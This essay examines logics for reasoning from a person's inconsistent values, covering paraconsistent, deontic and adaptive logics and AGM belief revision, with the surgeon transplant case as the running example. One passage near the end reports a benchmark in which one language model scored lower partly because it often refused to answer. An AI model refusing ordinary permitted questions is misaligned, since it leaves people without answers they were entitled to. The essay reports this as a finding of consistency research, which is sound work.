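An AI could keep reasoning from a person's inconsistent values if it used a logic in which fewer conclusions follow from a contradiction. Deontic explosion, which turns one conflict of duties into a duty to do everything, depends on three rules: aggregation, inheritance and explosion. For each rule, logicians have built systems that give it up. They have also built systems that suspend the rules only where duties conflict.

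### Giving up explosion

One of the simplest paraconsistent logics, in which contradictions don't imply everything, is the Logic of Paradox, which the philosopher Graham Priest devised. Classical logic has two truth values, true and false, and Priest adds a third, *both*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the usual meanings of the connectives carry over:

- "Not A" is true if A is false, and false if A is true. If A is both, so is "not A".
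- "A or B" is true if at least one of the two is true, and false if each of them is false. If A is both and B is only false, "A or B" is both.
- "If A, then B" means "not A or B". Logicians call this the material conditional.

An argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true (true, or both true and false) whenever all its premises are. The table shows three ways of assigning truth values to the transplant set that make all five commitments at least true. The letter z stands for a sentence unrelated to those commitments, such as "the surgeon ought to kill all six patients".

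| s | n | k | If s, then k | If n, then not k | c | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | both | both | both | true | false |
| both | true | false | both | true | true | false |
| true | both | true | true | both | true | false |

The first row shows that z doesn't follow from the commitments, because they are all at least true while z is simply false. The denial of c doesn't follow either. The classical derivation of z fails at disjunctive syllogism, since "k or z" and "not k" are at least true in this row but z is not.

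The other two rows show which conclusions we lose. In the second, k is simply false, so k doesn't follow from the set, even though the set contains both s and "if s, then k". The conditional means "not s or k", so it is at least true whenever s is both true and false. The third row shows in the same way that "not k" doesn't follow. We can conclude only that at least one of s, n and k is both true and false, which gives the surgeon no verdict on k.

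The loss also affects inferences that have nothing to do with the operation. Suppose the woman also believes that if the surgeon ought to keep her promises, she ought to go to her son's concert. Promises play no part in the conflict, but in the Logic of Paradox we still can't infer that the surgeon ought to go, because c might be both true and false. Drawing the obvious conclusion from a principle and a fact is the best example of what extrapolation should achieve, and this logic often prevents it.

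One remedy is to use a different conditional. Relevant logicians, who require the premises of a valid argument to have a real connection with its conclusion, don't define "if" using "or" and "not". Their conditional obeys modus ponens even when the premises are inconsistent. With it, the transplant set implies both k and "not k", but still not z. Many relevant logics also accept modus tollens, the rule that "if A, then B" and "not B" imply "not A". The contradiction then spreads back to s and n, because "if s, then k" and "not k" imply "not s", and "if n, then not k" and k imply "not n". As a result, the woman both accepts and rejects each of her two principles about killing and saving lives, though her view of promises is unaffected.

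The Brazilian logician Newton da Costa developed systems that keep modus ponens but let a reasoner mark certain sentences as consistent, and disjunctive syllogism is valid for the marked ones. If we mark c, which concerns promises, but not k, which concerns the surgeon, we can reason classically about promises without the contradiction about the surgeon implying every sentence. If we mark k by mistake, that contradiction implies every sentence again.

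### Paraconsistent logics of duty

In 1986 da Costa and Walter Carnielli added principles of obligation to one of these systems, so that a person could have a duty to do something and a duty not to do it without every act becoming obligatory. Marcelo Coniglio and Newton Peron later developed a family of such logics. In some of them the mark applies to duties, and conflicting duties about an act make everything obligatory only if the act is marked.

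Vaz and Maruchi (2025), in *Modeling deontic inconsistencies in moral dilemmas*, propose reading the mark as "this is not a dilemma". Sophie, whom the camp guard forces to choose between her children, ought to save her daughter and also ought not to, because saving her means losing her son. Since her situation is a dilemma, the act has no mark and nothing else follows from the conflict. A philosopher who thinks there are no real dilemmas can mark every act, so the same logic can express both sides of the dispute over whether real dilemmas exist.

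Vaz and Maruchi prefer a system in which the damage from a wrongly marked dilemma affects only duties. A person who reached such a result would have to revise her moral standards but could keep her other beliefs. Adding the principle that "ought" implies "can" weakens this protection. Aggregation gives Sophie a duty to save both children, so she would be able to save both and also unable to. The logic tolerates this contradiction, but the contradiction is no longer only about her duties. Vaz and Maruchi accept that anyone who combines real dilemmas with this principle and their preferred system is led to dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true.

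That is a lot to accept just to extrapolate the woman's values neatly. Most paraconsistent logicians hold the milder view that contradictions come from human error and that the logic limits what follows from them. An AI could take that view of her values without believing that the surgeon really does and does not have a duty to kill.

Paraconsistent logics of duty also lose some useful inferences. If Smith ought to fight or perform alternative service, and he ought not to fight, we can no longer infer that he ought to perform alternative service, because that inference applies disjunctive syllogism to the content of his duties.

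### Giving up aggregation

The remaining proposals usually keep classical logic, so they can't be applied to the transplant set as it stands. They tolerate a duty to kill alongside a duty not to kill, but the set implies that the surgeon both has and doesn't have a duty to kill, which is a contradiction. Meheus, Beirlaen and Van De Putte (2010) say in *Avoiding Deontic Explosion by Contextually Restricting Aggregation* that their system can't handle contradictions of this form. To apply these proposals, we have to replace "if n, then not k" with "if n, then the surgeon ought *not to kill* the healthy patient". This gives up deontic consistency, the principle that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

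On Bernard Williams's view, the surgeon has both duties but no duty to do both things together. One way to model this is to give her several standards, each with its own set of acceptable worlds. She kills the patient in every world acceptable by the standard of saving the most lives, and spares him in every world acceptable by the standard against killing. Something is obligatory if at least one standard requires it. No standard requires the impossible, so she has no impossible duty from which every other duty would follow. If one of the standards requires her to keep her promises, she has that duty too.

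The drawback is that compatible duties don't combine either. Suppose hospital rules require the surgeon to see a certain patient on Monday or Tuesday, and she has promised her son not to see patients on Monday. She plainly ought to see the patient on Tuesday. But in some worlds that satisfy the hospital rules she goes only on Monday, and in some worlds where she keeps her promise she doesn't go at all. Neither the rules nor the promise alone requires a Tuesday visit, so it doesn't follow that she ought to make one.

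Smith's duty to perform alternative service is lost in the same way. In his chapter for Gabbay and colleagues, Goble thinks that a logic of duty should explain why such conclusions seem to follow. The loss would be serious for an AI making plans, because most plans must satisfy several duties at once.

A natural compromise is to combine duties only under some condition. We have already seen that it isn't enough to require that a person could fulfil both. Meheus and colleagues present an argument of Goble's that other conditions of this kind fail too. Suppose that the surgeon ought to kill the patient and ought not to, and let B be any other act:

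1. She ought to kill him or do B. (by inheritance from the duty to kill)
2. She ought to spare him or do B. (by inheritance from the duty not to kill)
3. She ought to do both of these things. (by aggregation, if the condition holds)
4. She ought to do B. (because doing both of these things is logically equivalent to doing B)

If the condition concerns only the content of the combined duty, line 3 follows whenever B meets the condition. For example, if we combine duties only when the result is permitted, a single conflict makes every permitted act obligatory. A surgeon with conflicting duties who is permitted to have soup for lunch would have a duty to have it. So we also have to look at her other duties when deciding whether two duties may combine.

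### Giving up inheritance

Goble proposed restricting inheritance. In his logics, if A is obligatory and implies B, then B is obligatory, provided that A is also *permitted*. An act is permitted when there is no duty to refrain from it, so the condition limits inheritance to duties that are free of direct conflict.

This stops the argument above at line 1. The surgeon has a duty not to kill the patient, so killing him isn't permitted, and we can't infer a duty to kill him or do B. If she ought to phone a patient's family and write up his notes, and is permitted to do both, it still follows that she ought to phone the family. Goble's simplest version keeps aggregation, so the surgeon would have an impossible duty to kill the patient and spare him, but nothing else would follow from it. Other versions also restrict aggregation, so no impossible duties arise. Strasser and colleagues report that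 these logics avoid even the weaker forms of deontic explosion that Goble identified.

The drawback is that somebody has to supply the permissions. Without them, the duty to phone the family and write up the notes doesn't imply a duty to phone the family, even if the surgeon has no conflicts at all. Nor can we simply add a permission for every duty that looks innocent. Strasser and colleagues give an example whose form fits an ordinary working day:

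- The surgeon ought to attend a meeting in the morning.
- She ought to attend another in the afternoon.
- She ought to visit her father in the morning or the afternoon.
- She ought not to attend the morning meeting and visit him in the morning.
- She ought not to attend the afternoon meeting and visit him in the afternoon.

Any four of these duties are compatible, so the conflict is easy to miss. Suppose we mark the first three as permitted. From the duty to attend the morning meeting and the duty not to combine it with a visit, we can infer that she ought not to visit her father in the morning. By the same reasoning, she ought not to visit him in the afternoon, and so she ought not to visit him at all. This contradicts the permission we added to the third duty. Because the underlying logic is classical, the contradiction implies every statement.

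We would have to find the conflicts among a person's duties before we could safely use the logic, but we wanted the logic to help us find out what those duties imply. The marks in the paraconsistent systems raise a similar problem. An AI with millions of recorded commitments would need a reliable way to place the marks, and one mistake could be enough to cause an explosion. Goble is less optimistic about his own logics than he once was. He concedes that there is little reason to accept the restriction on inheritance except that it works.

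### Conclusions that can be withdrawn

Adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens and others developed in Ghent, remove the need to place the marks in advance. A reasoner assumes that each duty is free of conflict until the premises show otherwise. Whenever she relies on such an assumption, she records it beside the conclusion. If the assumption later becomes doubtful, she withdraws the conclusion.

Strasser and colleagues use Goble's restricted inheritance as the fixed part of their logic and add the full inheritance rule provisionally. In one of their examples, a woman ought to take a train to London and buy a ticket for it, but also ought not to take the train.

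| Line | Conclusion | Reason | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | She ought not to take the train. | premise | none |
| 2 | She ought to take the train and buy a ticket. | premise | none |
| 3 | She ought to buy a ticket. | from 2, by inheritance | The duty in line 2 has no conflict. |
| 4 | Either taking the train, or taking it and buying a ticket, is both obligatory and forbidden. | from 1 and 2 | none |

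The conclusion stands at line 3 because nothing in the proof so far casts doubt on the assumption. Line 4 follows because the duty in line 1, if it has no conflict of its own, implies a duty not to both take the train and buy a ticket, which conflicts with line 2. The duty in line 2 is now in doubt, so the reasoner withdraws line 3. This seems right, since there is no point in buying a ticket for a train that she may have a duty not to take.

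A withdrawn conclusion can also return, as line 3 would if she later found that only the other duty was in conflict. A conclusion is *finally* derived if, whenever further reasoning leads her to withdraw it, still further reasoning would restore it. An agent that acted at line 3 would have bought the ticket before it could withdraw the conclusion, so an AI using such a logic would need some idea of when it had reasoned for long enough.

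New premises can have the same effect. Meheus and colleagues describe a man called Johnson, who ought to pay taxes and either fight or perform alternative service, but also ought not to pay taxes and not to fight. His duties conflict over taxes, but their logic still yields the conclusion that he ought to perform alternative service, because the conflict doesn't affect that part. When his girlfriend persuades him that he ought not to perform it either, the conclusion no longer follows. An adaptive logic thus lets a person who has contradicted herself drop conclusions she should no longer trust when she learns more, which classical logic doesn't allow.

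Strasser and colleagues prove that their adaptive logics give exactly the results of standard deontic logic when a person's duties don't conflict. When some do conflict, the standard rules still apply to most of the others. In their version of Sartre's example, the student also has a duty to pay taxes and vote, and it follows that he ought to pay taxes, whatever he should do about his mother and the war.

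*An Adaptive Logic Framework for Conditional Obligations and Deontic Dilemmas* (Straßer, 2010) shows that a useful obligation can still be derived when duties conflict. Suppose Anne and Bob are drowning, and a rescuer can save only one of them. The duty to save Anne and the duty to save Bob each imply a duty to save Anne or Bob, provided the duty in question is not in conflict. The premises show that at least one of the two duties is in conflict, but not that both are. If we assume no more conflicts than we must, one of the duties is free of conflict, so the rescuer ought to save Anne or Bob and may not leave both to drown. A more cautious policy, which sets aside every duty that might be in conflict, would lose this conclusion.

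The same approach works for plain contradictions. Inconsistency-adaptive logics start from a paraconsistent logic and treat sentences as consistent wherever possible. If we start from the Logic of Paradox, we can again infer that the surgeon ought to go to her son's concert, because nothing casts doubt on c. But we have to withdraw both k and "not k", because each relies on a sentence that may be contradictory.

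### Which consequences should survive?

The results depend on how the duties are written down. Meheus and colleagues imagine a parent whose two children are getting married on the same day in different parts of the country. The parent ought to attend the daughter's wedding and buy her a present, and ought to do the same for the son. The parent can't attend both weddings but can buy both presents, and in Meheus and colleagues' logic it follows that the parent ought to buy both. In the more cautious logic that withdrew the duty to buy a train ticket, it would follow only that the parent ought to buy a present for one child or the other.

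Both sets of duties join two acts with "and", but the ticket is worth buying only if the woman takes the train, whereas the presents are worth buying in any case. A rule based only on the "and" cannot distinguish these cases. Meheus and colleagues reply that when one act depends on another, we should write the duty as a conditional: *if* she takes the train, she ought to buy a ticket. This is sensible, but an AI recording someone's values would have to understand such connections before the logic could help.

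Isolating a conflict is also hard. Meheus and colleagues had to define "conflict" carefully, because simpler definitions produced what they call a flip-flop logic. Such a logic is as strong as standard deontic logic when there are no conflicts, but a single conflict weakens it everywhere.

Strasser and colleagues admit that their own systems sometimes behave strangely. In one version, if we add to the London example a separate duty to take the train, the duty to buy a ticket comes back, although the added premise only makes the conflict more explicit. They also found a more complicated case that combines a conflict with an unrelated duty to do two things. The unrelated duty survives there, but a duty to do one of the two things no longer follows.

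### What should the surgeon do?

All of these logics protect the commitment about promises, at least as it stands, and none of them settles what the surgeon should do. With the material conditional, the Logic of Paradox yields no verdict. Relevant logics and da Costa's systems yield both verdicts. If we reject aggregation or restrict inheritance, she has a duty to kill the patient and a duty to spare him. Adaptive logics either leave her with both duties or withdraw both verdicts.

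The solution for Anne and Bob doesn't help the surgeon much. She can't fail to fulfil a duty to either kill the patient or not kill him. If we instead describe the conflict as one between saving the five and sparing the one, she has a duty to do at least one of these. This duty forbids her only to kill the patient and then let the other five die, which she already knew was forbidden.

Defenders of moral dilemmas will answer that this is how it should be. If the surgeon really has two duties that she can't both fulfil, a logic that produced a single verdict would leave out one of them, along with whatever she might owe afterwards to those she failed. Vaz and Maruchi, drawing on Williams, suggest that a person recognises a dilemma by experiencing moral error as inescapable. An accurate account of her values should include that experience.

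This is convincing for Sophie, whose reasons for saving each child are the same. It is less convincing for the surgeon, since almost everyone thinks the killing in the transplant case would be wrong. The woman's commitments may conflict only because she has stated one of them too strictly. A weaker logic would then preserve her mistake and make it look like a tragic choice. Vaz and Maruchi make a similar complaint about some uses of paraconsistent logic. They argue that a good solution to a paradox should explain what we had misunderstood as well as stop the paradox from making everything obligatory.

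Even if the dilemma is real, the surgeon can't avoid the choice by waiting, because the five will die if she does nothing. She can't treat it as a free choice either, because if she has both duties, neither option is permitted. An AI advising her could report the conflict and leave the decision to her, but an AI acting on its own would face the same choice.

Some adaptive logics also let certain duties take priority over others. The right priorities would give the surgeon an answer, but they are additional premises that someone has to choose.

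## Can the inconsistency be removed before the consequences are drawn?

The other main response to explosion is to keep classical logic and change the commitments. An AI would drop enough of a person's commitments to make the rest consistent, then work out what the remaining ones imply.

The AI has to take the steps in that order. Suppose it closed the transplant set first and then looked for the largest consistent parts of the result. The closure contains every sentence, so its largest consistent parts are complete descriptions of possible worlds. In some of these the surgeon ought to keep her promises, in others she has no such duty, and in others she ought to kill all six patients. If the AI kept what all the descriptions have in common, it would have only the truths of logic. If it picked one description, it would have an opinion about everything, but those opinions would come from its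 choice of description and not from the woman. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, classical logic has only one inconsistent closed set, and no repair of that set can restore the distinctions that closure erased.

So the AI has to repair the *base*, which contains only the commitments the woman holds in their own right. Inconsistent bases can differ from one another, as a saint's differs from a tyrant's. In 1991 the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson introduced the term *consolidation* for making an inconsistent base consistent by removing some of its more dispensable members.

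### A theory that began with legal codes

The theory behind consolidation grew partly out of the study of law. Around 1980 Carlos Alchourrón, a philosopher in Buenos Aires, and David Makinson, who had described the preface paradox, were studying how legal codes change. Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Change*, give an example. Suppose one Brazilian rule makes Brasília the capital and another requires the federal administration to be in the capital. The legislature then enacts a rule that the administration must be in Rio de Janeiro. The new rule is compatible with each of the old ones but not with both together. The legislature has evidently repealed something, but it could be either of the old rules, or both.

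In 1985 Alchourrón and Makinson joined Peter Gärdenfors to publish a general theory of such changes, known as AGM after their initials. It represents a person's beliefs by a closed set K, and its basic operation is *contraction*, which removes a sentence p so that the remaining beliefs no longer imply it. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, define a form of contraction with three steps:

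1. Find the *remainders*. A remainder is a part of K that does not imply p, but would imply it if we put back any other member of K.
2. Apply a *selection function*, which picks one or more of the remainders, ideally the best.
3. Keep the sentences that belong to every remainder picked.

This is *partial meet contraction*. It is called *maxichoice contraction* if the selection function always picks a single remainder, and *full meet contraction* if it always picks all of them. The same steps work on a base. To consolidate a base, we let p be a contradiction, so the remainders are the base's maximal consistent subsets.

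Alchourrón and colleagues also proved a *representation theorem*, which connects this construction to six conditions that Gärdenfors had proposed for contraction:

- Closure: the result is closed under consequence.
- Success: the result does not imply p, unless p is a truth of logic.
- Inclusion: contraction adds nothing.
- Vacuity: if K does not imply p, nothing changes.
- Extensionality: removing either of two logically equivalent sentences gives the same result.
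- Recovery: if we add p back, we regain everything we lost.

An operation on a closed set meets all six conditions if and only if it is a partial meet contraction. So anyone who accepts the conditions has to contract by selecting among remainders. Every selection function is compatible with the conditions, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one selection to another.

A selection function's choices need not follow any consistent order. Gärdenfors therefore proposed ranking a person's beliefs by *entrenchment*, or how reluctantly she should give each one up. Laws of nature, for example, should usually outrank single facts because they explain more. The ranking must be transitive. If p implies q, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, since she cannot consistently keep p while giving up q. And "p and q" must be as entrenched as at least one of its parts, because giving it up means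 giving up one of them. Logicians have proved that contraction by entrenchment is equivalent to partial meet contraction guided by a transitive preference.

Together, these three requirements imply that the person can compare any two of her beliefs, which is a lot to ask of someone's values. The woman who could not rank a nurse's life against a violinist's may also be unable to rank loyalty against honesty. Sten Lindström and Wlodek Rabinowicz dropped the comparability requirement in 1991, and in their version the same contraction can have several acceptable outcomes.

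### Why the base is a better place to work

Even when a closed set is consistent, removing one value from it can also remove an unrelated one. Suppose that the woman holds only s (the surgeon ought to do what saves the most lives), "if s, then k", and c (the surgeon ought to keep her promises). She then decides that she cannot accept k, the duty to kill the patient. Her closed set contains "if c, then k", because k implies it. She has never thought of this conditional, and it is absurd as moral reasoning, but together with c it implies k. Some remainders therefore contain the conditional but not c. Full meet contraction keeps only what all the remainders share, so it removes c.

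The encyclopedia describes an even worse operation that satisfies the AGM conditions for accepting new information but discards all of a person's old beliefs whenever the new information contradicts any of them.

This doesn't happen if she contracts the base. One remainder contains s and c, and the other contains "if s, then k" and c, so promise-keeping survives in both. Hansson proved a representation theorem for bases too, in which a condition called *relevance* replaces Recovery. She may give up a commitment only if some set of her other commitments, including all those she keeps, doesn't imply p by itself but does once that commitment is added. Adding the commitment about promises never makes this difference, so she has to keep it.

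Recovery is the most disputed of the original six conditions. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book is a novel, and gives up the belief that she had any children. He then learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery requires him to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter. If he works with a base that contains the two beliefs from the novel, he gives up both and doesn't regain either.

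### Four repairs of the transplant set

Another way to find repairs starts from the conflicts. A *kernel* is a set of commitments that produces the unwanted conclusion, here a contradiction, but would not produce it if any member were removed. An *incision function* picks at least one member of every kernel for removal.

The transplant set has a single kernel, which contains everything except c. We can therefore restore consistency by giving up any one of its four members:

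| Commitment given up | Verdict on k | Resulting position |
|---|---|---|
| s | not k | There is no general duty to save the most lives. |
| If s, then k | not k | There is such a duty, but it does not require this killing. |
| n | k | Killing an innocent person is sometimes a duty. |
| If n, then not k | k | The surgeon must kill the patient and must also never kill an innocent person. |

Each of these is a recognisable moral position. Most opponents of utilitarianism would give up s. Someone who gives up "if s, then k" might think that if surgeons killed patients for their organs, people would avoid hospitals and more would die in the end. The act-utilitarian gives up n. Believers in moral dilemmas hold the last position, because they accept that the same act can be both required and forbidden.

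All four repairs keep c. Each removes only one member of the kernel, so each also keeps at least one of the two principles, and "s or n" follows from all of them.

An AI might hold the conditionals fixed. "If s, then k" rests on facts about tissue types and the lack of other donors, and "if n, then not k" rests on a principle of deontic logic, so neither looks like a value that the woman might trade away. Makinson described a procedure of this kind in 1997, in which a core of beliefs is immune to revision. The AI could then keep s, which implies that the surgeon ought to kill and that n is false, or keep n, which implies that she has no duty to kill and that s is false. But fixing "if n, then not k" already rules out moral dilemmas, and logic alone doesn't determine which of the two repairs to choose.

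All these repairs are crude because each gives up a whole sentence. If the woman gives up s, she loses a principle that is still good when no one has to kill, such as when a surgeon must decide whether to treat one crash victim or five. Maranhão and colleagues acknowledge that contracting a base sometimes removes too much, whereas contracting a closed set can preserve some of what the lost rule implied. They describe *refinement*, which replaces a rule with a weaker version that has an exception. The woman could keep "the surgeon ought to do what saves the most lives, unless that means killing an innocent person". This follows from her original principle, read as covering every case, and is compatible with n.

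Courts use both methods. In many countries the police need one kind of order to search property and another to intercept communications, and it is unclear which kind covers old messages on a seized phone. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice first decided that the messages were communications, so a search order was not enough. It later decided that they were stored data and therefore property. Germany's Constitutional Court also declined to treat them as ongoing communication. The US Supreme Court, in *Riley v. California* (2014), instead made the digital content of phones an exception to the police's power to search.

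Alchourrón preferred changing the premises to weakening the logic. He objected that logics with retractable conclusions give up inferential power unnecessarily and hide the fact that the reasoner has revised a premise. After a repair, anyone can see which commitment the woman gave up or where she made an exception. But she does have to give something up. If Sophie really had a duty to each of her children, a repair that deleted one of the duties would leave no record of what she owed the child she lost.

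### Using every repair at once

The AI could also reason from all the possible repairs instead of choosing one. In *On inference from inconsistent premisses*, Rescher and Manor (1970) define two kinds of consequence for an inconsistent set. A sentence is an *inevitable* consequence if it follows from every maximal consistent subset, and a *weak* consequence if it follows from at least one. Logicians often call the first kind cautious and the second bold.

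The cautious consequences of the transplant set include c and "s or n". They also include "if not s, then not k" and "if not n, then k", so the AI could derive what each principle implies for the patient, but not which one to follow. If the woman also believes that a surgeon who ought to keep her promises ought to go to her son's concert, it follows that the surgeon ought to go. This conclusion does not follow in Priest's Logic of Paradox. Cautious reasoning keeps all of classical logic wherever there is no conflict.

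Sgaravatti suggests that a person has some reason to believe the bold consequences, since each follows from a consistent part of her commitments. They include both k and "not k", but not "k and not k", because no single repair implies both. The AI needs the same safeguard of remembering which repair each conclusion came from.

Rescher and Manor consider the bold consequences too broad to count as the content of the original set and the cautious ones too narrow. As a middle way, they prefer some of the maximal consistent subsets and accept whatever follows from every preferred subset. *A logic for reasoning with inconsistent knowledge* (Roos, 2024) presents a similar system. When a set of premises leads to a contradiction, the reasoner looks for the least preferred premise and, if several are tied, considers each in turn. If the woman ranked the two conditionals above s and n but could not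 rank s and n against each other, she would have the same two repairs as before.

Other compromises are possible. *A Strengthening of the Rescher–Manor Consequence Relations* (Batens 2003) lists five kinds of consequence based on maximal consistent subsets. The *free* consequences follow from commitments that no repair gives up. In the transplant set only c has this status, so the AI would lose "s or n". The *argued* consequences follow from at least one repair, while their negations follow from none. This rule allows more conclusions and excludes both k and "not k", but the conclusions it allows can together imply that the surgeon ought to kill all six patients. Call that sentence z. The sentence "k or z" follows from the act-utilitarian's repair, and no repair implies its negation. "Not k or z" qualifies in the same way, and the two together imply z. Batens notes that the argued consequences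 avoid explicit contradictions, such as a sentence and its negation, whereas the free and the inevitable consequences are consistent as a whole.

Bas van Fraassen developed a similar idea for duties in 1973. When we rejected aggregation outright, we could no longer derive Smith's duty to perform alternative service. We can derive it if we let duties combine whenever they belong to the same consistent subset, because the two duties it follows from are compatible.

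This also stops the argument that gave Sartre's student a duty to burn down the recruiting office, because that argument weakened one duty before combining it with the other. When only the original duties may combine, his duties have two maximal consistent subsets, one containing the duty to stay and the other the duty not to stay, and neither implies anything about the office. The rules are much the same as before, except that the student combines his duties before weakening them.

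The cautious and bold versions also match the two sides of the dispute about moral dilemmas. If the rescuer can save either Anne or Bob but not both, the bold version implies that he ought to save Anne and that he ought to save Bob, while the cautious version implies only that he ought to save one or the other, as opponents of dilemmas maintain.

### The same values in different words

All these methods depend on how the AI writes the commitments down. The encyclopedia illustrates this with two people, Abe and Bob. Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party supports it. Their beliefs have the same deductive closure. But when both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects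 Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to.

This seems right for Abe and Bob, because they had different reasons for the same belief. But the wording of a base may have nothing to do with anyone's reasons. Suppose the surgeon's professional oath contains a line about never killing an innocent person and always keeping promises, and the AI records it as one commitment, "n and c". This means the same as n and c recorded separately, and there are still four repairs. But the act-utilitarian's repair now removes promise-keeping along with the ban on killing, so c no longer follows from every repair and cautious reasoning no longer yields it. If the AI recorded all five commitments as one sentence, the only consistent part of the base would be the empty set, and the woman would lose all five.

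Repetition can also affect which repair the AI chooses. Suppose the AI adds "not k" to the list. The act-utilitarian must now give up both n and "not k", while the opponent of utilitarianism still gives up only s. If the AI prefers the repairs that keep the most commitments, it will decide against the killing. That may be reasonable if the woman judged the case independently of her principle. But if the AI derived "not k" from n and then stored it, it has counted n twice.

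Maranhão and colleagues find the same effect in law. In their example, a criminal code fixes the age of consent indirectly, through the age at which people become legally competent. A separate rule stating the age of consent makes no difference at first. But if legislators raise the age of competence from 14 to 16, the separate rule may keep the previous age of consent in force.

Splitting every commitment into its smallest parts would separate n from c, but logic does not determine what the smallest parts are. The principle s, for example, is equivalent to the pair of sentences "s or c" and "s or not c". Suppose the AI splits s in this way and leaves the other commitments as they were. One of the repairs now keeps "s or not c" and gives up both "s or c" and c. In that repair, n and the conditionals rule out s, so "s or not c" implies that the surgeon has no duty to keep her promises, even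 though that duty had nothing to do with the conflict.

Nobody would write s in that form, because we understand that saving lives and keeping promises are separate matters. An AI would need the same understanding before it could trust its repairs. Working with closed sets does not remove the difficulty, because Abe and Bob then have the same set of beliefs, and we need different selection functions to explain why they change their minds differently.

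### Finding the contradictions

An AI that followed Yudkowsky's "knew more" could not repair a person's values permanently, because each new fact may create a new conflict. AGM gives new information priority, so the person always accepts it and gives up something else. That suits a fact about tissue types better than a clever moral argument. Hansson's *semi-revision* adds the new sentence to the base and then consolidates the base, which may remove the new sentence. The base is inconsistent between these two steps, but this does no harm because the AI has not yet taken its deductive closure.

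The number of repairs grows quickly with the number of conflicts. Fifteen separate conflicts like the surgeon's would have 4 to the power of 15 repairs, or more than a billion. Kernels make this more manageable, since the AI could settle fifteen small conflicts one at a time. But conflicts often share commitments, and a person who gives up s to settle one conflict affects every other conflict that involves s.

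To find the kernels, the AI has to check whether sets of sentences are consistent. If the sentences are built from simple parts with "and", "or", "not" and "if", it could in principle try every combination of true and false for those parts. The transplant set has four simple parts (s, n, k and c), so there are only 16 combinations. With 300 parts, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Modern programs skip nearly all of the combinations and routinely solve much larger problems, but no known method is fast in every case. Checking whether a conclusion follows from every repair is probably harder.

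Moral principles raise a deeper problem because they are general. "Never kill an innocent person" applies to every person and every act, and expressing that requires first-order logic, which adds "for all" and "there is" to the connectives. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every argument in this logic, whether it is valid, so no procedure can determine, for every finite set of first-order sentences, whether it is consistent. A systematic search through all possible proofs will eventually find a contradiction if the set is inconsistent, but it may never end if the set is consistent.

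Some restricted languages avoid this problem, but an AI that used the full logic could not always confirm that its repairs were complete. It would have to act on commitments that might still contain a contradiction, and in classical logic a single contradiction entails every conclusion. A cautious designer might therefore have the AI repair the contradictions it finds and also use a weaker logic in case it misses any.

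Today's AI systems mostly do not store values as sentences. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tested whether language models keep to one position when a user asks them to argue each side of a public controversy, such as whether sweatshops do more harm than good. It used about 115,000 pairs of prompts and scored consistency from 0 to 100. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 69, partly because it often refused to answer, and the chat version of GPT-5 scored 19.

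Gupta and colleagues suggest that a training method based on AGM could in principle give a model consistent beliefs, and with them more consistent values, without a vast number of examples of good behaviour. Disagreement in the training text could indicate how entrenched each belief should be. For instance, "vaccines are good for society" might rank above "technology is good in itself". But nobody has operators that detect contradiction or consequence among the representations inside a neural network. An AI could instead write a person's values out as sentences and have a theorem prover search them for contradictions, but it would have to decide how to divide the values into sentences, such as whether the surgeon's oath was one commitment or two.

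## Which commitments should an extrapolation give up?

The four repairs of the transplant set lead to different conclusions about whether the surgeon ought to kill the healthy patient. Logic gives no reason to prefer one repair over another, so an AI needs some further rule for choosing. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several rules, which also give different answers about what the surgeon ought to do.

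### Giving up as little as possible

The most familiar advice is to change as little as possible. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) cites William James's 1907 version, in which people stretch their old beliefs just far enough to let a new one in. The simplest measure of a change is the number of commitments it removes. By that measure the four repairs tie, because each removes one.

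The tie depends on how the AI wrote s down. Suppose that in place of s it recorded three principles: the surgeon ought to save as many patients as she can, allow as few deaths as possible, and leave as few families bereaved as possible. Each principle has its own conditional leading to k. The rule now favours killing, because the woman can accept the duty to kill by giving up only n, while escaping it requires her to give up at least three commitments, one from each line of argument.

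Suppose instead that the AI left s whole and divided n into "never kill an innocent person", "never kill a patient" and "never take organs from someone who has not consented". The same rule would now favour sparing him, even though the woman's opinions about surgery barely differ between the two versions.

An AI could compare how much information each commitment carries instead of counting commitments. A general principle carries more information than a statement about one case, so the AI would keep s and n, which apply to every patient, and give up one of the conditionals, which concern only this patient. But "if s, then k" rests on medical facts, so denying it because the conclusion is unwelcome would be wishful thinking. Giving up "if n, then not k" instead leaves the surgeon in a moral dilemma.

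Some philosophers favour principles over judgements about cases for other reasons, but Lerner and Leslie (2013) argue against doing so. People often endorse false universal generalisations, such as "all ducks lay eggs", when only female ducks do. If moral principles work in the same way, "surgeons ought to do what saves the most lives" may be a generalisation that holds in most ordinary cases but that people mistake for a rule without exceptions.

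Preferring principles to judgments about cases doesn't settle whether to give up s or n, because both are principles. If the woman instead gives priority to judgments about cases, and judges directly that the killing would be wrong, as almost everyone does, then she has to give up s. Fanselow quotes Thomas Nagel's advice to trust intuitions over arguments, even when one cannot find the flaw in the argument. That would have been bad advice for a slave owner who intuitively saw nothing wrong with a slave auction.

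### Strong convictions and protected ones

Richard Brandt proposed a more precise rule while criticising the method he was describing. As Fanselow explains it, a person gives each belief a number for how strongly she holds it, then makes whichever revision leaves the highest total. If the woman holds n at 8 out of 10, s at 6, and everything else at 9, she gives up s. Someone with the numbers for s and n swapped gives up n.

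The problem of counting comes back here, because if the AI splits s into three principles that she holds at only 4 each, they total 12 and outweigh n.

There is also little reason to think strong convictions are more likely to be right. Fanselow imagines a dogmatist who would give up any other belief to preserve one favourite, whatever the evidence. Brandt's rule lets her keep it forever. Ignoring weak convictions can also do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes someone with far-right commitments who is somewhat drawn to equality and liberty but has little confidence in either. If he discards his hesitant judgements at the start, he loses the ones most likely to improve him.

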